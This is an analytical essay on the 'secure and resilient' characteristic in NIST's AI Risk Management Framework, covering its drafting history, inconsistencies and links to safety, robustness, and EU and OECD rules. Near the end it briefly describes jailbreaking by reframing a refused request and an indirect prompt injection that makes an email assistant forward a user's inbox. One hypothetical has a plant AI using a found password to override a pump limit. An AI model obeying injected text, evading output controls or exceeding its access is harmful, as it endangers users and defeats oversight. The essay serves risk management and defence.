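# "Secure and resilient" in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

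## The NIST framework and its definition of "secure and resilient"

"Secure and resilient" is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The AI RMF is a guide to managing the risks of AI systems for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use them. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework, but organizations don't have to follow it. According to the overview page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed to the framework over 18 months.

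NIST defines an AI system broadly, as any engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This includes both a bank's credit-scoring model and a chatbot. In the framework's diagram of the seven characteristics, "valid and reliable" is the base because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box because it relates to all the others. The other five are "safe", "secure and resilient", "explainable and interpretable", "privacy-enhanced", and "fair with harmful bias managed".

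NIST assigns no scores to these characteristics. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and does not prescribe how much risk an organization should accept. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict, and that a highly secure system may still be unfair. An organization that wants to call its system secure and resilient therefore has to decide for itself what counts as evidence.

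The second part of the framework contains the Core, which groups what organizations should do into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the whole organization. Map covers the context in which a system will run and the risks that arise there. Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers prioritizing and dealing with them. Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories. A profile applies the framework to one technology, sector or use. NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and the project's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, has an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

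### The drafts of March and August 2022

NIST arrived at the phrase in stages. The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released for comment on 17 March 2022, had no characteristic called "secure and resilient". It sorted the properties of trustworthy AI into three classes. The technical class held properties that designers and developers control directly and can measure by standard criteria: accuracy, reliability, robustness, and "Resilience or ML Security" (ML is machine learning, the training of models on data). The socio-technical class included safety, privacy and the management of bias. The third class, "guiding principles", included fairness, accountability and transparency.

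NIST meant the "or" in "Resilience or ML Security" literally. A model that could stand up to attacks, and to surprises in its environment more generally, was "resilient or secure", one property with two names. Chris McClean, who commented on the draft for the consultancy Avanade, objected to this. McClean wanted "a clear distinction" between security, meaning the prevention of misuse, abuse and attack, and resilience, meaning that operations continue through a failure, an outage or an attack. (Attacks turn up on both sides of McClean's line, which will matter below.)

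The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 18 August 2022, dropped the three classes and defined "secure" and "resilient" separately. The two words had already been paired in US policy, in Executive Order 13960, a 2020 order on federal agencies' use of AI. NIST matched the order's "secure and resilient" with its own in a table comparing its vocabulary with that of other documents. The same row listed "security & resilience" for the proposed EU AI Act and only "security" for the AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

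The wording went on changing until publication on 26 January 2023:

| | March 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Resilience or ML Security | Secure and Resilient | Secure and Resilient |
| What can be resilient | a model | AI systems | AI systems and the ecosystems around them |
| What it withstands | adversarial attacks, unexpected changes | adversarial attacks, unexpected changes | unexpected adverse events, unexpected changes |
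| How it degrades | no mention | "gracefully" | "safely and gracefully" |
| It returns to normal function after | no mention | "an attack" | "an unexpected adverse event" |
| Named security concerns | exfiltration | data poisoning, exfiltration | adversarial examples, data poisoning, exfiltration |

Nearly every change broadened the meaning of resilience. NIST first described it as a property of a model under attack, and later as a property of a system and its surroundings under almost any kind of stress. But NIST revised individual phrases and left some neighbouring sentences unchanged.

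### Section 3.3, clause by clause

The published definition takes up two paragraphs in section 3.3 of the framework. It begins with two ways that AI systems and their ecosystems can be resilient. The first is to withstand "unexpected adverse events", or changes that nobody foresaw in their surroundings or in how people use them. The second is to keep "their functions and structure" through internal or external changes and, where necessary, "degrade safely and gracefully".

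A hospital's triage model would be resilient in the first way if it kept ranking patients sensibly when an epidemic changed which patients arrived. The second way allows for graceful degradation, an engineering term for losing function in a limited, controlled manner under stress instead of failing all at once. For example, a delivery robot whose camera fails might slow down, steer by its remaining sensors and park at the kerb.

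NIST marks this sentence as adapted from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, *Trustworthiness*, a vocabulary from two international standards bodies. For "safe" and "robust", NIST quotes the same vocabulary directly and cites it, so "adapted" suggests that it changed something here. ISO sells the vocabulary and NIST does not reprint the entry, so the change has to be inferred from NIST's drafts. The clause about withstanding unexpected changes was already in the March 2022 draft, before ISO and IEC published the vocabulary in July. The clause about functions, structure and graceful degradation first appeared in August, together with the citation. NIST therefore probably borrowed the clause about functions, structure and graceful degradation and wrote the earlier one itself.

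"Safely" also looks like NIST's addition, since the August draft has only "degrade gracefully". The addition matters because a drone that slowly loses height over a crowd is degrading gracefully but not safely, and should not be called resilient.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary has two entries for resilience. ISO and IEC explain in the introduction that they kept several definitions of some terms for use in different domains. NIST uses one sentence for all domains, which joins two alternatives with "or".

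After describing resilience, the framework lists three "common security concerns". The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often in ways a person would ignore, so that a model gets them wrong. A few stickers on a stop sign, for example, might lead a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. For example, a spammer could open hundreds of mail accounts and use them to mark their own advertisements as "not spam". A filter trained on those reports will learn to let the advertisements through.

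Exfiltration means extracting a model, its training data or other intellectual property that the owner meant to keep inside the system. NIST refers specifically to leaks through endpoints, the interfaces through which users and other programs reach the system. A rival company might send a commercial model a million questions and train a copy on the answers. A user might get a chatbot to output a stranger's phone number from its training data.

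The framework defines secure systems as those that maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through "protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". These three properties are the standard triad of information security and are much older than the AI RMF. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. ISO/IEC has two definitions of integrity, one that nobody has altered the data without authority and the other that the data is accurate and complete. Availability means that authorized users can use the system when they need it. In a clinic's diagnostic system, leaking patients' scans breaches confidentiality, secretly editing the scans breaches integrity, and flooding the system with junk requests so that doctors can't log in breaches availability.

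ISO and IEC define information security as the preservation of these three properties, but NIST also specifies the means, and the resulting definition fits badly with the concerns NIST has just named. The person with the stickers never logs in to anything, the spammer has valid accounts, and the rival company pays for its queries. All of them could succeed against a system whose access controls work perfectly. The definition can still cover these attacks if "unauthorized use" means any use that the owner would forbid, which is perhaps what NIST intended, but then much depends on whether the owner has ever said what is forbidden.

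Elsewhere in the framework, NIST lists confidentiality, integrity and availability among the risks that AI shares with other software. In the August draft, that passage covered only training and output data. McClean pointed out that the integrity and availability of the system itself can also be major considerations, and the published text covers "the system and its training and output data". Because AI shares so many of these risks with other software, NIST refers readers of section 3.3 to two of its general guides, the Cybersecurity Framework and the Risk Management Framework. The latter is an older process for securing information systems of all kinds and is separate from the AI RMF.

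### Conflicts within the definition

NIST defines both words again in the second paragraph of section 3.3. Resilience is now "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", which is a different property from the one in the first paragraph.

If the delivery robot parks at the kerb and never runs again, it has degraded safely, as the first paragraph allows, but it is not resilient by the second paragraph because it did not return to normal function. A translation service that goes down completely in a power cut and restarts from a backup an hour later is resilient by the second paragraph. It is hard to see how it could be resilient by the first, since it neither withstood the power cut nor degraded gracefully.

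The robot remains a problem even if the first paragraph is read as giving sufficient conditions for resilience, not a definition. The first paragraph can be read that way because it says systems "may be said to be resilient" if they meet the conditions, but the second paragraph defines resilience with an unqualified "is".

The two paragraphs can be read more charitably as partial descriptions of one idea. ISO/IEC (2024) take roughly this approach in ISO/IEC 9837, a draft standard on the resilience of systems in general, where resilience involves the capabilities to "avoid, withstand, and recover from adversity". The draft uses "and" to join abilities that NIST spreads over two paragraphs. But NIST never states that a system needs all of them, so an organization that claims resilience under the AI RMF should specify which it means.

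The second conflict is that NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct characteristics", but says in the next sentence that "security includes resilience". It says security also covers protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks.

Resilience can be part of security and still be distinct from it, as a roof is distinct from its house. But if security includes all of resilience, then every secure system is already resilient, and the word "resilient" adds nothing to "secure and resilient". Floods, power cuts and changes in customers' habits would also become security matters, although none of them involves an attacker or unauthorized access.

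The conflict goes away if security includes resilience to attacks but not other kinds of resilience. The two characteristics then overlap, but neither contains the other. Preventing intrusions is part of security only, withstanding a power cut is part of resilience only, and continuing to operate through an attack or recovering from one is part of both. McClean proposed a similar distinction in 2022.

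The best evidence for this reading is the August draft, in which NIST defined resilience as the ability to return to normal function "after an attack". Under that definition, it made sense to include resilience in security, because recovering from attacks is part of security, as are avoiding them and protecting against them. For the published version, NIST replaced "an attack" with "an unexpected adverse event" but kept "security includes resilience", which looks like a leftover from the narrower definition. The rest of NIST's sentence also favours the narrow reading, since every activity it assigns to security concerns attacks. In the ISO/IEC draft on systems resilience, security threats are one source of adversity, alongside dangers to safety, business disruptions and internal faults.

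Still, the published text does not say that security includes only resilience to attacks. NIST left "resilience" unqualified, and earlier in the same sentence defined it to cover any unexpected adverse event. NIST also lists recovery from attacks as something security has *besides* resilience, which is odd if recovery from attacks is exactly what the two share. The August draft was not entirely consistent either, because its first paragraph already extended resilience to unexpected changes of every sort. NIST probably meant the narrow reading, but that reading adds a limit the text does not state, so anyone who relies on it in a policy or contract would do well to write it out.

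The last sentence of section 3.3 has a similar history. NIST writes that resilience is related to robustness (maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances) but goes beyond "the provenance of the data" to cover unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data. In March 2022, almost the same sentence described the single property "resilience or security". When NIST separated the two words, it applied the sentence only to resilience. Resilience therefore also covers adversarial use of a model, which most readers would consider a security matter.

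### The revision and the change of term

NIST is now revising the framework. A notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) cites the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House ordered the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Section 3.3 mentions none of these subjects, so the order gives NIST no reason to change the definition, though a revision would be a good opportunity to fix it. No draft of the new version seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision would be version 1.1, and only a major one would change the first number. NIST had already planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028.

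On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. SI in a NIST title does not have the meaning researchers normally give "superintelligence", which is AI far beyond human ability.

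NIST began changing its web pages within a day, although they still list the "AI RMF Team" as the framework's contact. It also now uses the new term in the titles of its publications. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on adversarial machine learning, a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

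## How "secure and resilient" differs from "safe" and "robust"

"Safe" concerns an AI system's effects on the world, and "secure and resilient" concerns what happens to the system itself. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework chapter that contains section 3.3, a system is safe if it does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, where safety work tries to stop a system from harming its surroundings and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders.

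NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and places it under "valid and reliable", beside accuracy. The wording comes from ISO/IEC, which adapted it from another of its standards, where a robust system had to perform under "any" circumstances. Hardly any system could do that, so "a variety of" is more realistic, but it means someone has to choose the circumstances.

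A system only has to be safe under conditions that someone has defined, whereas resilience is about events that nobody expected. Some engineers associate robustness with expected conditions. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (2025), on future wireless networks, ties robustness to a limited and known range of stresses, and resilience to recovery and adaptation under unknown ones. NIST makes this distinction less clear by extending robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) does not separate the two this way, because it treats robustness as one of four parts of resilience.

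The remaining difference in NIST's text is that a robust system maintains its performance, while a resilient one may lose performance temporarily if it does so safely and recovers. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, make a similar point about reliability, which they define as the probability that a system does not fail. A system designed for maximum reliability in normal operation can be brittle when something unforeseen happens, and a resilient system may fail often but recover each time.

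### Four incidents at a water plant

Suppose a water treatment plant uses an AI system to advise on chlorine. (Water is one of the sectors in NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute.) Once a minute the system reads sensors for flow, cloudiness and leftover chlorine and recommends a dose, which a human operator usually accepts. Too little chlorine leaves germs in the water, and far too much makes people ill. The plant has a bad year:

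- In a storm, lightning destroys the cloudiness sensor. The system detects the fault. Until an engineer replaces the sensor, it recommends a dose only when the other readings are clear enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to the operator.
- An attacker breaks into the plant's network and lowers the chlorine readings. The system recommends far too much chlorine, the operator accepts, and people fall ill.
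- The designers told the system to kill germs at the lowest cost, but forgot that chlorine forms harmful by-products when it reacts with plant matter in river water. The system works exactly as built, and the by-products accumulate.
- An attacker floods the system with junk requests until it shuts down. The operators set doses from a printed table, the water stays clean, and the system is back to normal an hour later.

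| | Safe | Secure | Resilient | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fails in a storm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacker alters the readings | no | no | no | no |
| Specification is harmful | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Attack forces a shutdown | yes | no | partly | no |

The storm made the system less available, but NIST's definition of "secure" concerns unauthorized access and use, and the storm involved neither. The system was resilient because it degraded safely and recovered. It wasn't robust, because its output fell. A backup sensor might have kept its advice as good as before, which would have made it robust too. If it had kept using the dead sensor's last reading, it could have recommended too little chlorine for the muddy storm water, in which case it would still have been secure but not safe, resilient or robust.

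When the attacker altered the readings, everything failed at once. But the "no" under "safe" assumes that the plant's "defined conditions" included false readings. If they covered only operation with correct data, the system would still meet NIST's definition of "safe" even while it poisoned a town. NIST doesn't specify who should define the conditions or whether they should include attacks.

No security measure would have prevented the by-products. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a similar example, a medical AI system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases. Robustness did not prevent the by-products either, because the system maintained its level of performance, but its designers had chosen the wrong measure of performance. Testing whether the system was "valid" in NIST's sense might have caught the mistake, since validation confirms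 that a system fulfils the requirements for its intended use, and those surely include drinkable water.

The forced shutdown is marked "partly" because the system returned to normal function, which meets one of NIST's two accounts of resilience, but did not withstand the attack or degrade gracefully.

### Putting a number on resilience

NIST gives no formula for resilience, so what follows is only an illustration. Engineers often add up the performance that a system loses between a disturbance and its recovery. If p(t) is the output at time t as a share of normal output, then

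loss = ∫ (1 − p(t)) dt

Suppose the storm cut the system's output from 60 recommendations an hour to 24, or 40% of normal, for two hours. The loss is (1 − 0.4) × 2 = 1.2 hours of normal function, or 72 missing recommendations. The forced shutdown cut output to zero for one hour, so the loss is 1 hour of normal function, or 60 recommendations. *On evaluating system resilience by the degree of order disruption* illustrates the same idea with a power system, where engineers measure lost generation in megawatts and the persistence of the loss in megawatt-hours.

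By this measure the system did better when it stopped completely than when it degraded gracefully. Whether it really did better depends on facts the measure leaves out. If the operators can manage without any advice for only half an hour, the complete stop is much worse. A 1% drop in output lasting five days would also count as a loss of 1.2 hours, and perhaps nobody would notice it. The altered readings would count as no loss, because the system kept issuing 60 recommendations an hour, although all of them were wrong. To register that loss, the plant would have to count only sound recommendations.

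Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte, in *Do we practice what we preach?*, distinguish three understandings of resilience, as a process, an outcome and a capacity. The loss figure measures the outcome of one incident. NIST defines resilience as an ability, which is closer to a capacity. One good recovery is limited evidence that a system can cope with whatever comes next. Paglioni and colleagues write that there is no unified measurement of a system's return to performance.

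In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) measured both properties in an AI system that recommends actions to power-grid operators. They ran it on a simulated grid and used three programs to disturb only the data it received. The first introduced random faults such as missing measurements. The second altered readings by up to 10%, too little for the grid's own checks to detect. The third was a trained AI system that learned when and how to attack.

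The paper measures robustness by comparing the system's performance with and without the disturbances. Under the random faults and the small alterations, the system's score and the time until the grid failed mostly stayed above 90% of normal. Under the trained attacker, both fell below 30%. Calling this system robust therefore means little unless the disturbance is specified.

To assess resilience, they measured the area between the normal and disturbed performance curves, as in the formula above, and how long the decline and recovery lasted. The area was 109 per thousand time steps under the trained attacker and 146 under random faults at a 40% rate, so by this measure the random faults did more damage. This is strange, given how early the attacker brought the grid down, but possibly a grid that has failed has no recovery left to measure. The results for random faults are also erratic, with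 an area of only 47 at a 20% fault rate and 55 at 60%. I would not certify anything based on these figures yet, and Tjhay and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

### Cases on the boundary

NIST made safety part of the definition of resilience by adding "safely" to "degrade gracefully", so a system that endangers people as it degrades is neither safe nor resilient. This overlap covers only systems that are degrading, so it excludes the plant's system, which had a harmful specification but never degraded. NIST also put some safety into robustness by adding that a robust system should minimize potential harm to people if it operates in an unexpected setting.

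Shutdown is another difficult case, because NIST lists the ability to shut a system down among its practical approaches to safety, yet a system that has shut down is not available. If the plant's system stops because its readings contradict each other, it has done the safe thing, and it is still secure because nobody gained unauthorized access. Whether it is resilient depends on what was required of it. The ISO/IEC draft on systems resilience notes that requirements under adversity can differ from those in normal operation. If the plant decided beforehand that the system should stop and alert the operator whenever its readings conflict, then by stopping it did what was required. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, also includes fail-safe design among the means of resilience.

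This works only because the plant has operators and a printed table. In an unstaffed plant, a system that stopped dosing would send untreated water to people's taps. An automatic stop also gives attackers a new target, since anyone who can feed the system contradictory readings can switch it off. Lin and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown mechanisms can become single points of failure unless they are secured too.

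Misuse by an authorized user is harder to classify. A manager with a valid login might enter false readings to save money on chlorine. This breaches no access control, but section 3.3 counts misuse of a model or its data under resilience. Lin and colleagues would sort such cases by intent. They call it a safety problem when a user relies in good faith on wrong medical advice from a chatbot, and a security problem when a user deliberately tricks the chatbot into bypassing its filters.

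Intent is often unclear, though. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area of casual users who provoke AI systems out of curiosity or for fun, and give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. At the plant, a bored operator might type in absurd readings to see what happens. NIST's wording helps here because "unexpected or adversarial use" covers both the operator and the manager, whatever either intended.

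A system can also do harm with no attacker and no misuse. Suppose the plant lets its system control the pumps directly and instructs it to keep the daily average of chlorine on target. After a morning of low doses, the system brings up the average with one very large dose at dinner time. This is a safety failure but not a security failure, because the system used only the access it had. If it had found a password and used it to override a limit on the pumps, the AI system would have been an intruder with unauthorized access. The pump controls would clearly not have been secure in that case, but NIST's definition of "secure" fits it awkwardly because the definition concerns the protection of AI systems.

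### How the OECD and the EU group the same ideas

The OECD covers all three properties in a single principle, "Robustness, security and safety", which is Principle 1.4 of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024). Under this principle, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and "other adverse conditions". The 2024 revision added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. All four incidents at the water plant would come under this principle.

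The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. That is close to what NIST means by "resilient". But NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft comparison table, places the OECD's "robustness" beside "valid and reliable". An organization that relied on the table could file its evidence about withstanding attacks under the wrong characteristic.

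Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and also resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as covering unintentional causes and cybersecurity as covering intentional ones. On this reading, resilience is part of both rather than a separate requirement. The article will apply to some high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

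Under the EU's scheme, the storm is a robustness issue and both attacks on the plant are cybersecurity issues. The harmful specification fits under neither, because safety is an aim of the whole Act rather than a heading in this article. The case of the manager with the valid login is hard to place because it involves neither a fault nor an unauthorised third party.

The EU's distinction is also fairly new. Nolte and colleagues trace it to the Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines had put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and one of the Act's recitals still groups the ideas that way, a leftover much like NIST's "security includes resilience". The new distinction conflicts with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which also covers unintentional threats, even though a certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity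 under the AI Act.

### Whether NIST should keep them apart

The usual argument for separating safety from security is that accidents and attacks have different causes and need different specialists and remedies. Lin and colleagues give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors but doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum. To detect tampering, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a check for implausible readings would catch the plant's dead sensor but not an attacker who kept the false readings plausible.

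Safety and security engineers also calculate risk differently. Safety engineers can often use past data to estimate how often a fault will occur, and then reduce the average harm. Security engineers have to assume the worst case because, as Qi and colleagues write, an attacker who controls the conditions may be able to cause a failure every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times.

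Organizations that use a single word for both safety and security can also forget one of them. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in a 2023 report by Touvron and colleagues on a language model. A word count is weak evidence, but they also give a stronger example from medicine. Makers of medical devices already had to follow a risk management process for safety, yet in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity.

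The best argument against separating safety from security is that real incidents can involve both. When the attacker altered the plant's readings, a security failure caused a safety failure, and separate teams could easily have missed it. The safety team might have assumed the data was correct, and the security team might not have known which doses were dangerous. An operator who sees a strange reading can't tell a broken sensor from an attack, and has to distrust the reading and dose by hand in either case. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) accordingly defines resilience to cover both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. The remedies can also interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues note that training a model heavily to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

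I find the argument from causes and remedies convincing, but it supports the EU's distinction better than NIST's. NIST does not separate accidents from attacks, because its "resilient" covers both storms and intruders and its "safe" covers harm from either. If different causes need different specialists, the division should be between "secure" and "resilient", which NIST keeps under one heading.

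A better defence of NIST's distinction is that harm to a system and harm by a system can occur separately. The plant's by-products hurt people while the system was working normally, and the forced shutdown disabled the system without hurting anyone. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) adds some evidence from AI agents that carry out physical tasks. Disturbances raised the agents' average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3, and the resilience measures could not be reduced to success rates, task completion or safety.

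Using separate headings causes few problems if an organization checks each incident against all of them. At the water plant, the safety team would add false readings to its "defined conditions", and the security team would get a list of the dangerous doses.

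## The characteristic in the framework's tasks and in the 2024 generative AI profile

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers testing under the Measure function, which has one subcategory for each of the seven characteristics. The one for "secure and resilient" is Measure 2.7. In its single sentence, NIST calls for organizations to evaluate and document how secure and resilient a system is, based on what they identified under the Map function.

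Measure 2.6, on safety, is longer and more demanding. It begins "The AI system is evaluated regularly for safety risks", again as identified under Map. Before deployment, the organization has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk (the risk left after treatment) is within the organization's risk tolerance, and that the system "can fail safely", especially when used "beyond its knowledge limits". Safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, live monitoring and how quickly people respond when the system fails.

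Both subcategories refer back to Map, but none of Map's 18 subcategories names safety, security or resilience. The closest is probably Map 1.6, under which an organization collects the requirements for its system, but NIST's example there is about privacy. The water plant would have to add its own requirement, for example that the chlorine system must alert the operator within ten seconds of losing a sensor. Otherwise testers would have no requirement to test the system against under Measure 2.7.

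### Safe failure comes under safety

Failing safely is part of Measure 2.6, although section 3.3 makes safe degradation part of resilience. It fits under Measure 2.6 because a system that fails dangerously hurts people whatever made it fail, but the evidence for resilience then comes from two tasks. When the storm destroyed the plant's cloudiness sensor, the system stopped making recommendations it couldn't support, which is evidence under Measure 2.6. Its return to normal after the repair is evidence under Measure 2.7. A security team that works only through Measure 2.7 could therefore call a system resilient without having observed how it fails.

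Neither subcategory mentions graceful degradation. A system can fail safely by stopping altogether, if someone else can take over, but that isn't degrading gracefully. An organization could therefore complete both subcategories without finding out how much function its system keeps under stress.

NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, a voluntary companion to the framework, has suggestions for every subcategory, including seven for Measure 2.6. It suggests that organizations test systems under stress, monitor them in real time, rehearse their incident response plans, and compare the results with their risk tolerance. It also suggests that they collect statistics on injuries, downtime, response times and performance outside the normal range.

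NIST makes nine suggestions for Measure 2.7. The main one is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and examine how the system fails or whether it can return to normal function afterwards. NIST also suggests tracking downtime, response times and "time-to-bypass", presumably the time a tester needs to get past a defence. Other suggestions are to share attack patterns with organizations that run similar systems, have suppliers undergo security audits, and use watermarks to deter people from copying data and models.

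The lists for Measure 2.6 and Measure 2.7 both include down time and response times, so one log could serve both teams. The lists differ more in what an organization should improve. Under Measure 2.6, it should widen the range of conditions in which the system can fail safely, and under Measure 2.7, the range of "security conditions" in which the system can return to normal function.

But NIST suggests odd means of returning to normal: authentication, throttling (limiting how many requests a user can send), differential privacy (adding noise so that outputs reveal little about any one person) and robust machine learning. Throttling can help a flooded system recover, but authentication mostly keeps people out, and differential privacy can't undo a leak. NIST is listing preventive measures as if they were means of recovery, perhaps because it carried over the confusion in section 3.3, which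 the Playbook reprints almost in full. The reprint keeps "security includes resilience" but drops the puzzling phrase about the provenance of the data.

### The twelve risks of generative AI

The generative AI profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or that it makes worse. After each description, NIST lists the relevant characteristics of trustworthy AI.

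| Risk | Secure and resilient | Safe | Other characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons information | no | yes | explainable |
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | no | yes | fair, valid, explainable |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | yes | yes | none |
| Data privacy | yes | yes | accountable, privacy-enhanced |
| Environmental impacts | no | yes | accountable |
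| Harmful bias or homogenization | no | no | fair, valid |
| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance) | no | yes | all the rest |
| Information integrity | no | yes | accountable, valid, explainable |
| Information security | yes | yes | privacy-enhanced, valid |
| Intellectual property | no | no | accountable, fair, privacy-enhanced |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | no | yes | fair, privacy-enhanced |
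| Value chain and component integration | yes | yes | all the rest |

NIST links "secure and resilient" to four of the generative AI profile's twelve risks, fewer than any other characteristic. It links "safe" to ten, "explainable and interpretable" to five, and the other four characteristics to six each. Every risk linked to "secure and resilient" is also linked to "safe". The twelfth risk, which concerns datasets, models and software from outside suppliers, is linked to all seven characteristics.

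Some of the gaps are hard to explain. Under homogenization, NIST warns that many systems may depend on the same few models, which then become "single points of failure". If a hundred hospitals used one model and it failed, they would all be affected at once. This is clearly a problem of resilience, especially as the 2023 definition covers the ecosystems around AI systems, but NIST links homogenization only to fairness and validity. Similarly, section 3.3 lists the exfiltration of intellectual property as a common security concern, and the profile's intellectual property risk includes the exposure of trade secrets, but NIST does not link that risk to security.

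NIST gives no reasons for any of the links. It directs readers to section 3 and to tables in Appendix B for the mapping, but the mapping is in section 2, and Appendix B is a list of references. This suggests that NIST rearranged the profile late and didn't recheck this part, so a missing link is only weak evidence that NIST saw no connection.

### Jailbreaking and weapons information

NIST defines jailbreaking as "manipulating prompts to circumvent output controls". For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to build a bomb, get a refusal, and then ask again while pretending to be writing a thriller. NIST mentions jailbreaking in its discussion of dangerous, violent or hateful content, and jailbreaking is probably why it linked that risk to "secure and resilient". The link is consistent with section 3.3 of the framework, which extends resilience to the abuse and misuse of a model.

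NIST links weapons information only to "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", although someone who wants a chatbot's help with nerve gas also has to get past output controls. Just before it defines jailbreaking, NIST notes that novel prompts can get around restrictions on outputs, and that this is also relevant to weapons information, data privacy, information security and obscene content. Of those four, NIST links only data privacy and information security to "secure and resilient".

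In a footnote, NIST offers one possible grouping of the risks, which puts weapons information under misuse by humans and violent recommendations under malfunction. This makes the choice of characteristics even stranger, because "secure and resilient" covers misuse but is listed for the malfunction risk and not for the misuse risk.

One defence of the mapping is that the weapons risk also includes specialized tools for designing chemicals and organisms. A scientist with full permission could use such a tool to produce something dangerous without circumventing anything. This is a reason to put "safe" first, but not to leave out "secure and resilient". A somewhat weaker defence is that weapons information is a matter of safety because it harms the outside world and not the model, but the same is true of violent content.

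The profile's suggested actions follow the same pattern. NIST numbers each action by its subcategory, so that MS-2.7-007 is the seventh under Measure 2.7, and tags it with the risks it addresses. Three actions under Measure 2.6 have the tag for weapons information, including MS-2.6-007, which calls for regular checks for ways around a system's safety measures, but no action under Measure 2.7 has it. An organization that followed the tags would have its safety team look for jailbreaks that produce weapons information, while its security team tested adversarial prompts that produce violent content. The same jailbreak may produce both kinds of content, so each team should tell the other when it finds one.

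### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The profile's information security risk combines attacks on AI systems with attacks that AI makes easier.

The main example of an attack on AI is prompt injection, giving a generative AI system input that makes it behave in unintended ways. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the prompt. By this definition, a jailbreak is a direct injection meant to get past output controls, although NIST discusses the two under different risks. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the prompt in material that the system will probably retrieve. For example, an attacker might use invisible text on a web page to make an email assistant forward the user's inbox to a stranger. According to NIST, researchers have shown that indirect injections can steal proprietary data and run malicious code on a remote machine.

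NIST's other example is data poisoning, which section 3.3 already named. Both kinds of attack threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, so they fit the 2023 definition. As with the attacks in section 3.3, the definition applies only if "unauthorized use" covers what the hidden text did.

Attacks that use AI are harder to fit under "secure and resilient". NIST is concerned that generative AI lowers the barriers to hacking, malware and phishing, and in 2024 it cited reports that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Suppose a criminal subscribes to a chatbot and uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. The chatbot has leaked nothing, nobody has tampered with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and it is still available to every customer, so its security has not been compromised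 under NIST's definition. The hospital's computers were not secure, but they are not the AI system that the organization is assessing.

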